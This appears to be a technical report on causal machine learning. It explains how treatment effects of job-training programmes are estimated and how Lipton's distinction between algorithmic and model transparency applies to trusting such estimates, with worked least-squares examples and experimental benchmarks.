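# Algorithmic transparency and model transparency in causal machine learning

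## How machine learning is used to estimate a causal effect

Causal machine learning uses machine learning to estimate how much an action changes an outcome, such as how much a drug changes survival or a training course changes earnings. Ordinary machine learning predicts an outcome but doesn't estimate what would happen if somebody intervened. Algorithmic transparency, a term from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, means understanding the fitting algorithm, which is the procedure that takes data and returns a result. Model transparency means understanding the fitted model, which is the particular function, with its learned numbers, that the algorithm returned for one dataset. How much analysts need of either depends on how they produce the causal estimate. The effect of training courses on earnings is a useful example because economists have studied real programmes since the 1970s, and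 some of those programmes ran randomised trials that provide results to check the methods against.

### Potential outcomes and average effects

Suppose an unemployed man might join a course. Y(1) is what he would earn a few years later if he joined, and Y(0) is what he would earn if he did not. These are his two potential outcomes, and the effect of the course on him is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Tax records will eventually show Y(1) if he joins or Y(0) if he does not, but never both, so nobody can observe the effect on one person. Better records or more people would not solve this, because one of the two outcomes is missing for every person. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, trace the name for this, the "fundamental problem of causal inference", to the statistician Paul Holland.

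Machine learning researchers mostly judge a method by how well it predicts data held back from training. Someone who predicts house prices, for example, can hold back a few hundred sales and see how far off the predictions were. Wager and Athey (2017) point out in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* that causal estimates generally can't be tested this directly, because the treatment's effect on each held-back person is not observed. Trust in the estimates therefore has to rest more heavily on statistical theory about the procedure.

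Averages are within reach even though individual effects are not. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) across a population, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Studies of training often narrow it to the people who enrolled, because, as Imbens and Xu remark, it makes little sense to wonder what a course for the hard-to-employ would do for people with stable jobs and high pay. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average among people who share given characteristics:

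CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here X is the list of recorded characteristics, or covariates (such as age, schooling and past earnings), and x is one profile, for example a 25-year-old who left school early and earned nothing last year. The CATE is an average over everyone with that profile, however long the list is. Some papers, including the tutorial *Causal Machine Learning for Policy Evaluation*, call the CATE for the full list an "individual average treatment effect", which readers can easily mistake for the effect on one person.

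### Identification and estimation

A randomised trial assigns people to training at random. Those who aren't assigned to it resemble, on average, those who are, so their mean earnings can stand in for what the trainees would have earned without it. The National Supported Work demonstration, an American programme of the 1970s for people with very poor job prospects, used random assignment. In the subset of its male participants that most later research uses, training raised 1978 earnings by an estimated $1,794.

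In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde examined what would have happened without random assignment. He kept the trainees but replaced the control group with people from national surveys. Imbens and Xu repeat the exercise on that later subset of 185 trained men. The trainees earned $8,497 less in 1978 than men in the Current Population Survey (CPS), and $15,204 less than men in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). The course and the trainees were the same, but the survey men were older and better educated, and had earned around $14,000 (CPS) or $19,000 (PSID) in 1975, against about $1,500 for the trainees.

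Past earnings are a confounder here, meaning a variable that affects both the outcome and who gets the treatment. Men with a poor earnings record were more likely to enter the programme, and they would have earned less in 1978 with or without it.

Whether data could reveal the effect at all, and on what assumptions, is a question of identification. Estimation is the calculation that follows. For a comparison of trained and untrained people, identification usually rests on two assumptions. (A third, which mostly goes without comment, is that one person's earnings do not depend on whether other people took the course. It would fail if graduates in a small town competed for the same few jobs.)

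Unconfoundedness means that among people with the same covariates, who took the course is as good as random, so knowing that a man enrolled doesn't help predict what he would have earned without it. The assumption fails if motivated people are more likely both to enrol and to find work, and motivation is not among the covariates. Some tests on the observed data can cast doubt on the assumption, but none can settle whether it holds.

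Overlap is a condition on the propensity score, e(x) = P(trained | X = x), which is the probability of receiving the treatment given the covariates. For the ATE, this probability must be strictly between zero and one for every profile. For the effect on participants alone, it only needs to be below one. If every man with a given profile took the course, there are no untrained men with that profile to compare them with, so any estimate for that profile is an extrapolation. Analysts can inspect overlap in the data, unlike unconfoundedness. When Imbens and Xu plotted estimated propensity scores for the trainees and the survey men, many trainees had scores that were not close to any survey man's.

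The division matters because more data and cleverer algorithms improve only the estimation. Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern methods to LaLonde's original, larger male sample. Once they had trimmed the data so that the groups overlapped, most of the methods agreed fairly closely, but most of the estimates were negative, at odds with the experiment. Agreement among methods is evidence that the calculation is stable, but not that the assumptions hold. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025), a guide to one of the main estimation methods, states that the method becomes useful only after the researcher has defined the quantity she wants and understood the assumptions that link it to the data.

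### From data to estimate

Even tax records for the whole United States contain too few people to adjust for covariates by matching each trainee with untrained people who are identical on all of them. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) shows that sorting earnings in each of the past five years into ten bands, then adding detailed industry in two of those years and county of residence, gives about 10^13 possible profiles. That is some 100,000 for every working-age adult in the country, so almost all of the profiles are empty. Analysts therefore use machine learning to fit a model that uses information from people who are similar but not identical. The process has five steps.

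1. **Choose the covariates.** The analyst decides which characteristics to adjust for, all of them dating from before the course. Chetty and colleagues used five years of earnings and employment, the employer's industry, age, sex, marriage, children, and a description of the neighbourhood.
2. **Fit the nuisance models.** One model predicts the outcome from the covariates and another predicts the treatment, which amounts to estimating the propensity score. Statisticians call them nuisance models because the estimate needs them although nobody cares about them for their own sake: no ministry commissions a study to learn how county of residence predicts wages. Chetty and colleagues trained their outcome model only on people who never enrolled, so for each trainee it supplies a guess at Y(0).
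3. **Combine them into an effect estimate.** The crude way is to subtract predicted from actual earnings and average over the trainees. Double machine learning combines the nuisance models in such a way that small errors in them largely cancel out of the effect estimate.
4. **Model how the effect varies.** The result is an effect model, a function that gives the treatment effect for each covariate profile. A causal forest, one common way of getting it, uses an ensemble of decision trees to decide how much weight each similar observation should have in estimating a CATE. Studies that want only an average skip this step.
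5. **Summarise it for a reader.** Thousands of numbers become a chart, a table of subgroups or one figure with a margin of error. For Year Up United, a one-year programme for disadvantaged young adults, Chetty and colleagues report a gain of $10,116 a year, with a standard error of $636. A randomised trial of the same programme had found $9,627, with a standard error of $891.

The tutorial mentioned above carries out the third and fourth steps on simulated data, where the true effect is known. Its 5,000 simulated jobseekers gain an average of 5.63 months of work over a 30-month period from taking a course. Simply comparing trained and untrained people gives an estimate of 5.11 months. This is too low because caseworkers steer people who speak little Dutch into the course, and these people already have worse job prospects. Double machine learning gives 5.52 months. The true effect varies from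 7.6 months for people who speak no Dutch to 3.1 months for native speakers. The tutorial assumes unconfoundedness, so its results show only that the estimation works when that assumption holds.

These steps work less well on real data, particularly the fourth. Imbens and Xu fitted a causal forest to the supported-work trainees twice, once with the experimental control group and once with men from the Current Population Survey. The estimated effects for different profiles ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the experimental controls, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the survey men, and in that second analysis the course appeared to leave more than a quarter of the trainees worse off. A closely related method had estimated an average effect near the experimental figure in both cases, so a study can evidently get the average about right and still get the variation badly wrong.

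Recent evidence on average effects is more encouraging. Chetty and colleagues compared their estimates with 37 randomised trials of training and employment programmes and found a correlation of 0.93. Their typical bias was $1,717 a year, compared with roughly $4,000 to $4,500 for older kinds of regression on the same trials. They still reject the hypothesis that their estimates are unbiased. One source of error is that many adults sign up for training just after losing a job. The covariates stop before the job loss, so the model predicts earnings that are too high in the year of enrolment. This error fades within a year or so because the shock is temporary. The algorithm alone does not explain the good result, because it did much worse when restricted to LaLonde's covariates. The researchers could measure the bias only because they had the 37 trials for comparison.

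### One algorithm, many fitted models

Least squares is the simplest place to see a fitting algorithm and a fitted model come apart. The algorithm is a rule: among all equations of a given form, pick the one that makes the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted values as small as possible. Suppose the form is

earnings = a + b × trained

where "trained" is 1 for people who took the course and 0 for everyone else. With a single yes-or-no variable like this, the b that least squares returns is exactly the difference between the two groups' mean earnings. So on the supported-work data b is 1,794 with the experimental controls, −8,497 with the Current Population Survey and −15,204 with the Panel Study. That is one fitting algorithm and three fitted models. Somebody who knows everything about least squares could not tell from that knowledge whether b is positive. Somebody who has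 only the equation can read b at a glance, and has no way of telling from it whether the untrained people came from a coin toss or a survey.

Christoph Molnar makes the same distinction in *Scope of Interpretability*, part of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. He writes that understanding an algorithm requires neither the data nor any model it has learned. He considers least squares highly transparent in this sense because statisticians have studied it thoroughly.

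A fitted least squares model is also easy to read, at least when it is short. Most models in causal machine learning are harder to read. A decision tree splits people by a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether they earned over $5,000 last year or are under 30, and predicts the average for each resulting group. A person can follow a single tree from start to finish. A random forest averages hundreds or thousands of such trees, each grown on a random part of the data, and it usually predicts better than a single tree. It is also a standard example of a black box, a model whose path from inputs to output nobody can follow in general terms, even when every number in it can be inspected. Yet the procedure for growing the forest is short enough for a student to learn in an afternoon.

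Regularisation is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, often by pulling its predictions towards the overall average or its coefficients towards zero. This improves prediction but can bias a causal estimate. Trainees tend to be poorer than average, so if a model pulls its estimate of what they would have earned without the course up towards the average, the course will look less useful than it was. Double machine learning is designed partly to correct for this.

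A fitted model can also be a poor guide to which variables matter. IZA World of Labor's *Machine learning for causal inference in economics* describes a study that ran the lasso, a regularised regression that drops weak predictors, on ten random subsamples of one housing dataset. The number of rooms appeared in some of the ten fitted models but not in others, although their predicted prices were highly correlated. Rooms and floor area carry much the same information, and the lasso picks between them more or less arbitrarily. An analyst who looked at only one fitted model might well conclude that rooms do not matter, unless they knew this about the algorithm.

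A causal study gives readers more than one model to understand. For each trial, Chetty and colleagues fit an outcome model and a propensity model five times, so that every prediction comes from models trained on other people. Each estimate therefore uses ten fitted models, and the comparison with the 37 trials uses 370. All of them are fitted using one set of instructions, which takes up a few pages of the paper.

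## What Lipton meant by algorithmic transparency

By the mid-2010s, machine learning researchers regularly called their models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, compared papers that did this and concluded that the word covered several distinct ideas, some of them in conflict. One of these ideas is algorithmic transparency, the idea that somebody can understand a learning algorithm without understanding the models it produces.

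Lipton had already distinguished the algorithm from the model in 2015, as a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an article for the data science site KDnuggets, he wrote that a person might understand a learning algorithm without fully understanding the model it produced. That person might be able to say whether the model is the best of its type, or how well it will probably do on new cases. Lipton doubted that most people wanted this kind of understanding. In his experience, those who use models ask about "the model level, not the algorithm level".

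*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop paper, gave algorithmic transparency its name, and a computing magazine published a revised version in 2018. Both versions are about supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples to predict an output from an input. Causal questions come up mainly as a reason to look inside a model. For instance, a regression might show a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, and scientists could then test whether the drug was the cause.

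### Transparency and post hoc explanation

Lipton's main distinction is between transparency and post hoc explanation. A model is transparent to the extent that people understand how it works. A post hoc explanation is information that people extract from a model after fitting it, and it need not show how the model works. In one of his examples, a model classifies a tumour as malignant and also picks out the known tumours that are most similar by its own measure. A doctor can learn from the comparison without knowing how the model measures similarity. SHAP, a popular tool that divides a prediction among the inputs, also gives post hoc explanations.

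People can explain an opaque model post hoc without replacing it with a simpler, less accurate one, but the explanation may be plausible and wrong. Lipton compares this to university admissions, where officials have attributed their decisions to qualities such as leadership, often disguising racial or gender discrimination. He points out that humans are not transparent in any of his senses and can offer only post hoc explanations.

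### The three levels of transparency

Within transparency Lipton distinguishes three levels: the whole model, its parts, and the algorithm that trained it.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to a prediction. In the first version of the paper, Lipton guessed that most people could do this for a linear model with 20 parameters, and that few could contemplate a thousand at once. On this view, a model's size matters more than its type, so a deep decision tree or a regression with thousands of terms may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The 2018 article adds the complication that a tree can have a great many branches even though each prediction follows one short path through them. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel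 objects that tracing one path is too weak a test, because a program could pass it if someone can follow the single input that leads straight to an error message.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs don't meet this requirement. Lipton also warns against trusting an explanation just because it is intuitive. In a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

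An invented example shows how the sign can change. Suppose 80 of 100 frail people and 20 of 100 robust people have had the vaccine. Among the frail, 20% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the robust, the figures are 5% and 10%. The vaccinated were less likely to catch flu in both groups, but overall 17% of them fall ill, against 14% of the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are frail. A regression on vaccination alone gives a coefficient of +3 percentage points, and a regression that also includes frailty gives −7.5. Both equations are short and easy to read, but the shorter one omits frailty, which is a confounder. A reader who takes its coefficient as the effect of the vaccine will wrongly conclude that the vaccine raises the risk of flu.

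Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton writes that it can exist even when nobody can simulate the model or give its components an intuitive meaning. His example is the error surface of a linear model, whose height at each possible set of coefficients is the total error those coefficients produce. He writes that researchers know the shape of this surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on datasets they have never seen. The 2018 article adds that such a proof gives some confidence that systems that retrain themselves automatically on new data will work properly. Anyone who fits 370 models from one set of instructions has a similar reason to want a proof.

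The proof is short for least squares. Let y be the list of outcomes, X the table of inputs with one row per person and one column per input (plus a column of ones for the constant), and b the list of coefficients. The total error is S(b) = ‖y − Xb‖², the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted outcomes. If b* is a point where this sum is as small as possible, then moving away from it by any step d gives

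S(b* + d) = S(b*) + ‖Xd‖²

The added term is never negative, so the surface has no local minimum above the global minimum where an algorithm could get stuck. The solution is unique if the added term is zero only when d is zero, which is true exactly when no column of X is a weighted sum of the others (full column rank).

Lipton leaves this condition out, and ordinary datasets can break it. Take the equation for training and earnings, and add a second variable that is 1 for everybody who did not take the course:

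earnings = a + b × trained + c × untrained

Raising a by $100 and lowering b and c by $100 each leaves every prediction unchanged, so no single set of coefficients has the lowest error. The same happens whenever there are more columns than people, such as 2,000 inputs for 500 jobseekers. One common remedy, ridge regression, adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, so that only one set minimizes the error plus the penalty.

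The uniqueness theorem also doesn't guarantee that the estimated effect is correct. For the supported-work trainees, least squares shows a gain when the comparison group is the experimental controls and a large loss when it is the survey men, and the solution is unique in both cases.

### Linear models and deep networks

Lipton wrote the paper partly to challenge the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of simple calculations, which may use millions of learned numbers called weights. Lipton accepts the belief for algorithmic transparency, but he denies that linear models are strictly more interpretable, because a linear model with very many inputs is not simulatable and one with heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable.

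Engineered inputs are quantities an analyst constructs from raw data, such as the logarithm of the ratio between a patient's latest reading and the previous week's average. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, while linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to predict as well. Lipton cites his own work with David Kale and Randall Wetzel on clinical records, where linear models approached the performance of neural networks only with such inputs. He concludes that choosing between linear models and deep networks often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability.

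That is rather generous to networks. Lipton's own definition of a decomposable model requires intuitive parameters and calculations as well as intuitive inputs, and a deep network's weights are not intuitive. He wrote more carefully in the KDnuggets article that people may have to choose between simple models with uninterpretable features and simple features with uninterpretable models. The choice is also less pressing when each column of data already has a plain meaning, such as age or last year's earnings, because a regression and a causal forest can both use those columns unchanged.

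### What theorists have since proved about neural networks

Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning lacked algorithmic transparency because researchers did not understand how the training procedures worked and could not guarantee in advance that they would succeed on new problems. Theorists have since solved part of this problem.

Most training uses some form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A network's error can have many local minima, so the procedure might settle in one that is not the lowest. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) proves that if a shallow network is large enough relative to the data, gradient descent reaches the global minimum of the training error, and the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor with each step. *Gradient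 Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the result to deep networks. These early proofs needed networks far larger than anybody used. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) reduced the required number of weights by several orders of magnitude, so that it grows only in proportion to the number of training examples.

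None of this gives a network the unique solution that a well-behaved regression has. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights, produces a different set of parameters but the same predictions. More seriously, a low error on the training data does not ensure good predictions on new data. Kawaguchi and Huang found that networks covered by their guarantee predicted unseen examples well when the data were natural and failed when the data were random, so an analyst cannot tell from the guarantee alone which will happen. Convergence also depends on the setting. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2024) presents non-convergence results for two standard training methods.

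Theorists still describe the gap as wide. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, calls the foundations of why training reaches a low error, and why the result then works on new data, poorly understood. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more hopeful and describes pieces of a theory that are starting to emerge, but it also calls present understanding primitive and most training methods products of trial and error. Lipton's remark is now too sweeping as a statement about theorems, but it remains a good description of how people train networks in practice.

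### Separating the algorithm from the fitted model

Four familiar cases show that good theory about an algorithm and a readable fitted model can occur separately.

| | A person can read the fitted model | A person cannot read the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| **The algorithm provably finds the best fit of its kind** | A short regression | A regression on thousands of engineered features |
| **The algorithm carries no such guarantee in ordinary use** | A small tree found by greedy search | A large neural network |

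The long regression is algorithmically transparent even when several sets of coefficients fit equally well, because the algorithm still finds the smallest possible error. A unique solution requires full column rank or a penalty such as ridge, but neither helps anyone understand thousands of coefficients on quantities with no everyday meaning.

The tree is the reverse case, because it may be small enough to read in full, but its reader can't assume that it is the best tree of its size. Most tree algorithms are greedy, meaning that at each step they make the split that reduces the error most, and they never go back. Suppose that young people in cities and older people in the countryside earn $30,000, that everybody else earns $20,000, and that the four groups are equally large. Splitting by either age or place leaves an average of $25,000 on each side, so neither first split reduces the error.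 A greedy algorithm may then stop at once or split on something irrelevant, even though a tree that used both variables would predict everyone's earnings exactly.

Greedy search satisfies Lipton's two questions about algorithms if they are taken literally. It always stops, and with a fixed rule for breaking ties it returns the same tree for the same data. But it fails the test he proposed in 2015, which was whether someone could say conclusively that the model is the best in its class.

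A model can also be simulatable or decomposable without being both. A regression with a thousand plainly named inputs may be decomposable, though nobody could work through it in reasonable time. If an analyst has reduced hundreds of columns to three abstract scores, a person can work out a prediction from a regression on those scores by hand in a minute, but its coefficients may mean nothing to them.

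The table is based on algorithmic transparency meaning provable properties. If it only means knowing how the algorithm works, the small tree moves to the top row, since greedy splitting is easy to explain. Even the neural network becomes debatable, because the basic rule of gradient descent fits in a few lines.

### How the meaning of the term changed

The looser meaning entered causal machine learning. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning*, credit the term to Lipton and describe it as "understanding of the fitting algorithm". They contrast it with "just model transparency" and argue that people who work with causal estimates need both. The glossary at the end of their paper defines neither term.

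Rehill and Biddle's interpretation allows kinds of evidence that Lipton's examples do not suggest. For instance, they propose that a placebo test, which reruns the analysis with a fake treatment, could provide algorithmic transparency for an average effect. Such a test is an experiment on one dataset and proves nothing about convergence. They also note that causal estimators have to rely on theorems, such as proofs that an estimate approaches the true value at a known speed as the data grow. These theorems are closer to what Lipton meant. "Model transparency" is Rehill and Biddle's own term, not one of Lipton's levels. It includes simulatability and decomposability, and probably some of what he would call post hoc explanation, because they define transparency in general as the ability to get useful information about the workings of a black-box model.

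Other authors have moved the term from the algorithm to the fitted model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, define algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from its input to its output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) has nearly the same definition. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues still use Lipton's example of the error surface, which belongs to training, so their account mixes the two meanings. They also nest the levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This follows from their definition, because anyone who can work through a model by hand knows how it produces its output. It doesn't follow from Lipton's, because a person can calculate with a three-term equation without knowing how it was fitted.

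Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, stay closer to Lipton on algorithmic transparency but use "model transparency" differently from Rehill and Biddle. For them a neural network has a transparent model, because people can write its structure down mathematically. They add design transparency, which depends on whether the designer had reasons for choices such as the number of layers. On algorithmic transparency, they contrast networks with kernel methods, which predict by comparing new cases with known ones. A kernel method can have one reproducible solution, which makes it algorithmically transparent. The training rule for a network is easy to state, but its settings are often chosen by rules of thumb and its error surface has several local minima, so a second run may reach a different solution. Roscher and colleagues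 therefore judge the solution "not (fully) algorithmically transparent".

Molnar's version in *Scope of Interpretability* is closer to Rehill and Biddle's. He describes algorithm transparency as knowing how an algorithm learns and what kinds of relationships it can learn. For example, someone can explain, without having seen any particular network, that image-recognition networks learn to detect edges in their lowest layers. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the book's 2025 edition, he sorts approaches by whether people can interpret the entire model, parts of it or single predictions, and does not include the training algorithm.

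Creel instead divides transparency into knowledge of the algorithm, of how the code carries it out, and of how the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. She points out that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that is learned, and that Lipton's term covers only the first. Her first category includes both, so it is too coarse to separate a fitting algorithm from a fitted model. But her second category covers code, which Lipton's scheme leaves out. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that nobody in their field had known about. An economist who fully understands the theory of double machine learning could likewise use a faulty package without knowing it.

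Governments use the phrase in another sense, to mean disclosure. When Britain launched a standard for public bodies in November 2021, the Central Digital and Data Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) described algorithmic transparency as communicating clearly how those bodies reach decisions and what role algorithmic tools play. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* now defines it as "being open about how algorithmic tools support decisions". The standard is mandatory for all government departments, and for arm's-length bodies (public agencies that work at some distance from ministers) that deliver public or frontline services or deal directly with the public. It is only recommended for the rest of the public sector. Such disclosure is independent of understanding. A department could publish a complete record of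 a tool that none of its staff understand, and a company's engineers may know every property of an algorithm that the company keeps secret.

The broad meaning of algorithmic transparency is the most practical for causal work, because analysts need to know many things about a fitting algorithm besides convergence theorems, such as whether it pulls its estimates towards an average. From here on, this report uses the term in that broad sense and uses "Lipton's stricter sense" for provable properties such as a unique solution. "Model transparency" refers to the fitted model, as a whole or part by part, and "disclosure" means publishing the fact that a government uses an algorithm.

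## Why a causal estimate calls for understanding both algorithm and model

Rehill and Biddle base their case for both kinds of transparency on how people come to trust causal estimates and how they use them. They don't set out the argument formally, but it can be put in five steps.

1. Nobody observes a true treatment effect, so an analyst can't score an effect estimate against held-out data as she would score a prediction.
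2. Trust in the estimate therefore rests on causal assumptions and on proven properties of the estimator.
3. A person usually interprets the estimate and decides what to do about it. To give it the right weight, that person has to be able to question it.
4. Mistakes can enter at any step between the data and the estimate. Some come from the fitting algorithm, and others are visible only in the fitted model.
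5. So the people who produce and use causal estimates need to understand both, as far as they can.

The proven properties include how fast the error shrinks as the data grow. For a typical estimate of an average effect, quadrupling the number of people halves the error. The error in nuisance models can shrink more slowly, so that halving it takes sixteen times as many people. Inspecting a fitted forest would not show either rate, because both are properties of the procedure.

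Rehill and Biddle mention the lack of observed effects only briefly, although they say it underlies everything else. They give more space to the human side, and borrow the phrase "theory of machine" from Jennifer Logg, who studies how people use algorithmic advice. The phrase means a person's understanding of how an algorithm reaches its results, by analogy with the understanding of other minds that lets people judge human advice. They argue that for a causal analysis, this understanding has to cover both the model and the algorithm that produced it.

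A person usually makes the decision in government, but this is less true in business. *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods* (Rehill and Biddle, 2023) calls a model's power direct if it makes decisions and indirect if it informs somebody who does. A model that chooses which of a shop's customers get a discount has direct power. In a standard account of Australian policy-making, five steps separate an evaluation from a decision, including consultation and the choice of policy instruments. These steps give an official many chances to stop a bad inference, but a model she can't understand may lead her to a worse decision than a simpler analysis would have.

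### Usability and accountability

Rehill and Biddle distinguish two purposes of transparency. Usability means helping analysts and decision-makers understand the process that generated the data. Accountability means informing the people subject to the resulting policy, who may want to criticise it and find out who is responsible.

One example is a vaccination campaign that publishes material in several languages and works for everybody except Vietnamese speakers. An analysis that shows this pattern is usable, because an official can then check whether the Vietnamese material is any good. If the analysis did not show the pattern, Vietnamese speakers would have reason to ask who chose the model and why nobody noticed the problem. Sometimes the analysis may be so complex that nobody can trace the mistake to a person, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

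The two purposes can conflict. Suppose a minister relies only on a short linear summary of how the effects in a causal forest vary. Her critics only need to understand the summary, not the forest. If she uses better tools to explore the forest in detail, her critics will need equally good tools to reconstruct her conclusions. In his thesis, *Essays on public policy evaluation with the causal forest*, Rehill treats usability as by far the bigger concern in policy evaluation.

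Rehill and Biddle expect more understanding from analysts than from decision-makers. They expect an analyst to be able to question everything that happens between the data and the estimate. A decision-maker should understand enough to catch flaws that the analyst missed and to decide how much the evidence should count. Rehill and Biddle see no need for even the analyst to interpret the nuisance models, as long as the analyst can tell when those models have failed to remove confounding.

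### A readable equation with a misleading coefficient

Least squares shows why a readable model isn't enough. Suppose there are 1,000 jobseekers in a city and 1,000 in the countryside. Half of the city group and a tenth of the rural group take a training course. Within each group, chance alone decides who takes it, so place is the only confounder. The course raises yearly earnings by $1,000 in the city and by $3,000 in the countryside, which makes the ATE $2,000. An analyst adjusts for place by fitting

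earnings = a + b × trained + c × rural

and gets a b of about $1,529. Anybody can work through this equation by hand, and every term in it has a plain meaning. Most readers would take $1,529 for the average effect of the course, which is too low by almost a quarter, and nothing in the equation would warn them.

The explanation is in the algorithm. The equation has only one b for both places, so b has to be a compromise. In a group of N people, of whom a share p took the course and gained τ on average, any choice of b adds N × p(1 − p) × (b − τ)² to the sum of squared errors. The two groups are the same size, so least squares minimises (in thousands of dollars)

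0.25(b − 1)² + 0.09(b − 3)²

and the solution is

b = (0.25 × 1 + 0.09 × 3) / (0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 1.53

City people are half the population but get 74% of the weight. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the treatment within a group, and it is largest where half the people are treated. A group in which everybody or nobody took the course would get no weight at all. Collecting more data doesn't change these weights. The estimate can even have the wrong sign. If the course had lowered rural earnings by $2,000, b would be +$206, while the true average effect would be −$500.

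Angrist (1998) derived these weights in a study of whether voluntary military service raised Americans' later earnings. In Angrist's numerical example, one group makes up 64% of the veterans but gets 26% of the weight in the regression.

Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, splits the same coefficient differently, into the average effects on treated and untreated people. The smaller group tends to get the larger weight. In the jobseeker example, the 600 people who took the course gained $1,333 on average, and the other 1,400 would have gained $2,286. The effect on those who took the course gets 79% of the weight, although they are only 30% of the jobseekers. Słoczyński attributes this to using least squares, which is best at predicting outcomes that happened, to answer a causal question about outcomes that didn't happen.

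He also applied this to the supported-work trainees and the men from the Current Population Survey. Trainees make up 1.1% of that sample. The regression gives an effect of $794, almost exactly the estimated effect on the trainees ($796), while the estimate for the whole sample is −$4,930. That last figure extrapolates to men with steady jobs, and few people would want it. Still, the coefficient is a sensible estimate of the effect on the trainees and has the wrong sign for the effect on the whole sample. A reader can't tell from the equation alone which effect it estimates.

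Such lopsided samples are common. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studied pay in 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements, 13% of them for remote jobs. In a regression of pay on remote status, 81% of the weight falls on the effect for remote jobs.

Machine learning doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Does Regression Produce Representative Causal Rankings?* (2024) shows that the same weights arise in the partially linear model, which lets the covariates affect the outcome in any way but gives the treatment a single constant effect. Double machine learning often uses this model, so an analyst can have excellent nuisance models and still report an average she didn't intend.

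Hazlett and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, trace the weights to a mistake in the equation, which leaves out the differences in effect. They propose letting the effect vary with the covariates. Adding a term for trained × rural to the jobseeker equation gives an effect of $1,000 in the city and $3,000 in the countryside, and averaging over the population gives the correct $2,000. This reduces precision somewhat, though not much when there are few covariates. The repaired equation is just as readable as the original, but the analyst has to know enough about least squares to see that the original needs repair.

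Knowing the algorithm isn't enough either. Someone who knows the formula for the weights still needs the data and the fitted models to find out how many people took the course in each place and how much the effects differ. Without those numbers, she can't say how far b is from the ATE. If the effects don't differ, b is right whatever the weights are.

There are also errors that neither kind of understanding would reveal. A language model had labelled which of Farahat's advertisements were for remote jobs, but it missed 55% of the remote ones, disproportionately those with better pay. As a result, the estimated pay premium for remote work was about 9% instead of about 15%. An economist could have fully understood both least squares and the equation without suspecting this. Farahat found the error by having a sample of the advertisements read again, including some that the language model had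 not marked as remote.

### Experimental benchmarks and reliability

One might object that nobody needs to understand a method whose estimates keep matching the results of randomised trials. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked. The best evidence for this view is that Chetty and colleagues' estimates closely followed the results of their 37 trials.

The history of LaLonde's data is less encouraging. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed part of his male sample with propensity score methods. Their estimates were close to the experimental result, and many later researchers tested their own methods on the same data. When Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with men from the Current Population Survey, every modern method they tried showed a gain, and several came close to the experimental $1,794. After they trimmed the sample to improve overlap,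 all the estimates centred on the new experimental figure of $1,911.

With men from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the same methods gave estimates from $4 to $2,420. Trimming brought these estimates closer together but made them all negative, whereas the trial showed a gain of $306 for the same trainees. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference. Imbens and Xu also used the methods to estimate the course's effect on earnings in 1975, before it began. The true effect is zero, but every method showed a large loss with either group of survey men. Imbens and Xu conclude that the good results with the first survey may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence".

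A method can therefore match a trial by luck, and it can be reliable for one purpose but not another. Imbens and Xu re-examined the causal forest whose estimated effects for different trainees had been far from the experimental ones. After trimming, the estimates roughly matched the experimental ones when the comparison group came from the Current Population Survey. When the comparison group was men from the Panel Study, they still ranged from −$5,088 to $1,571.

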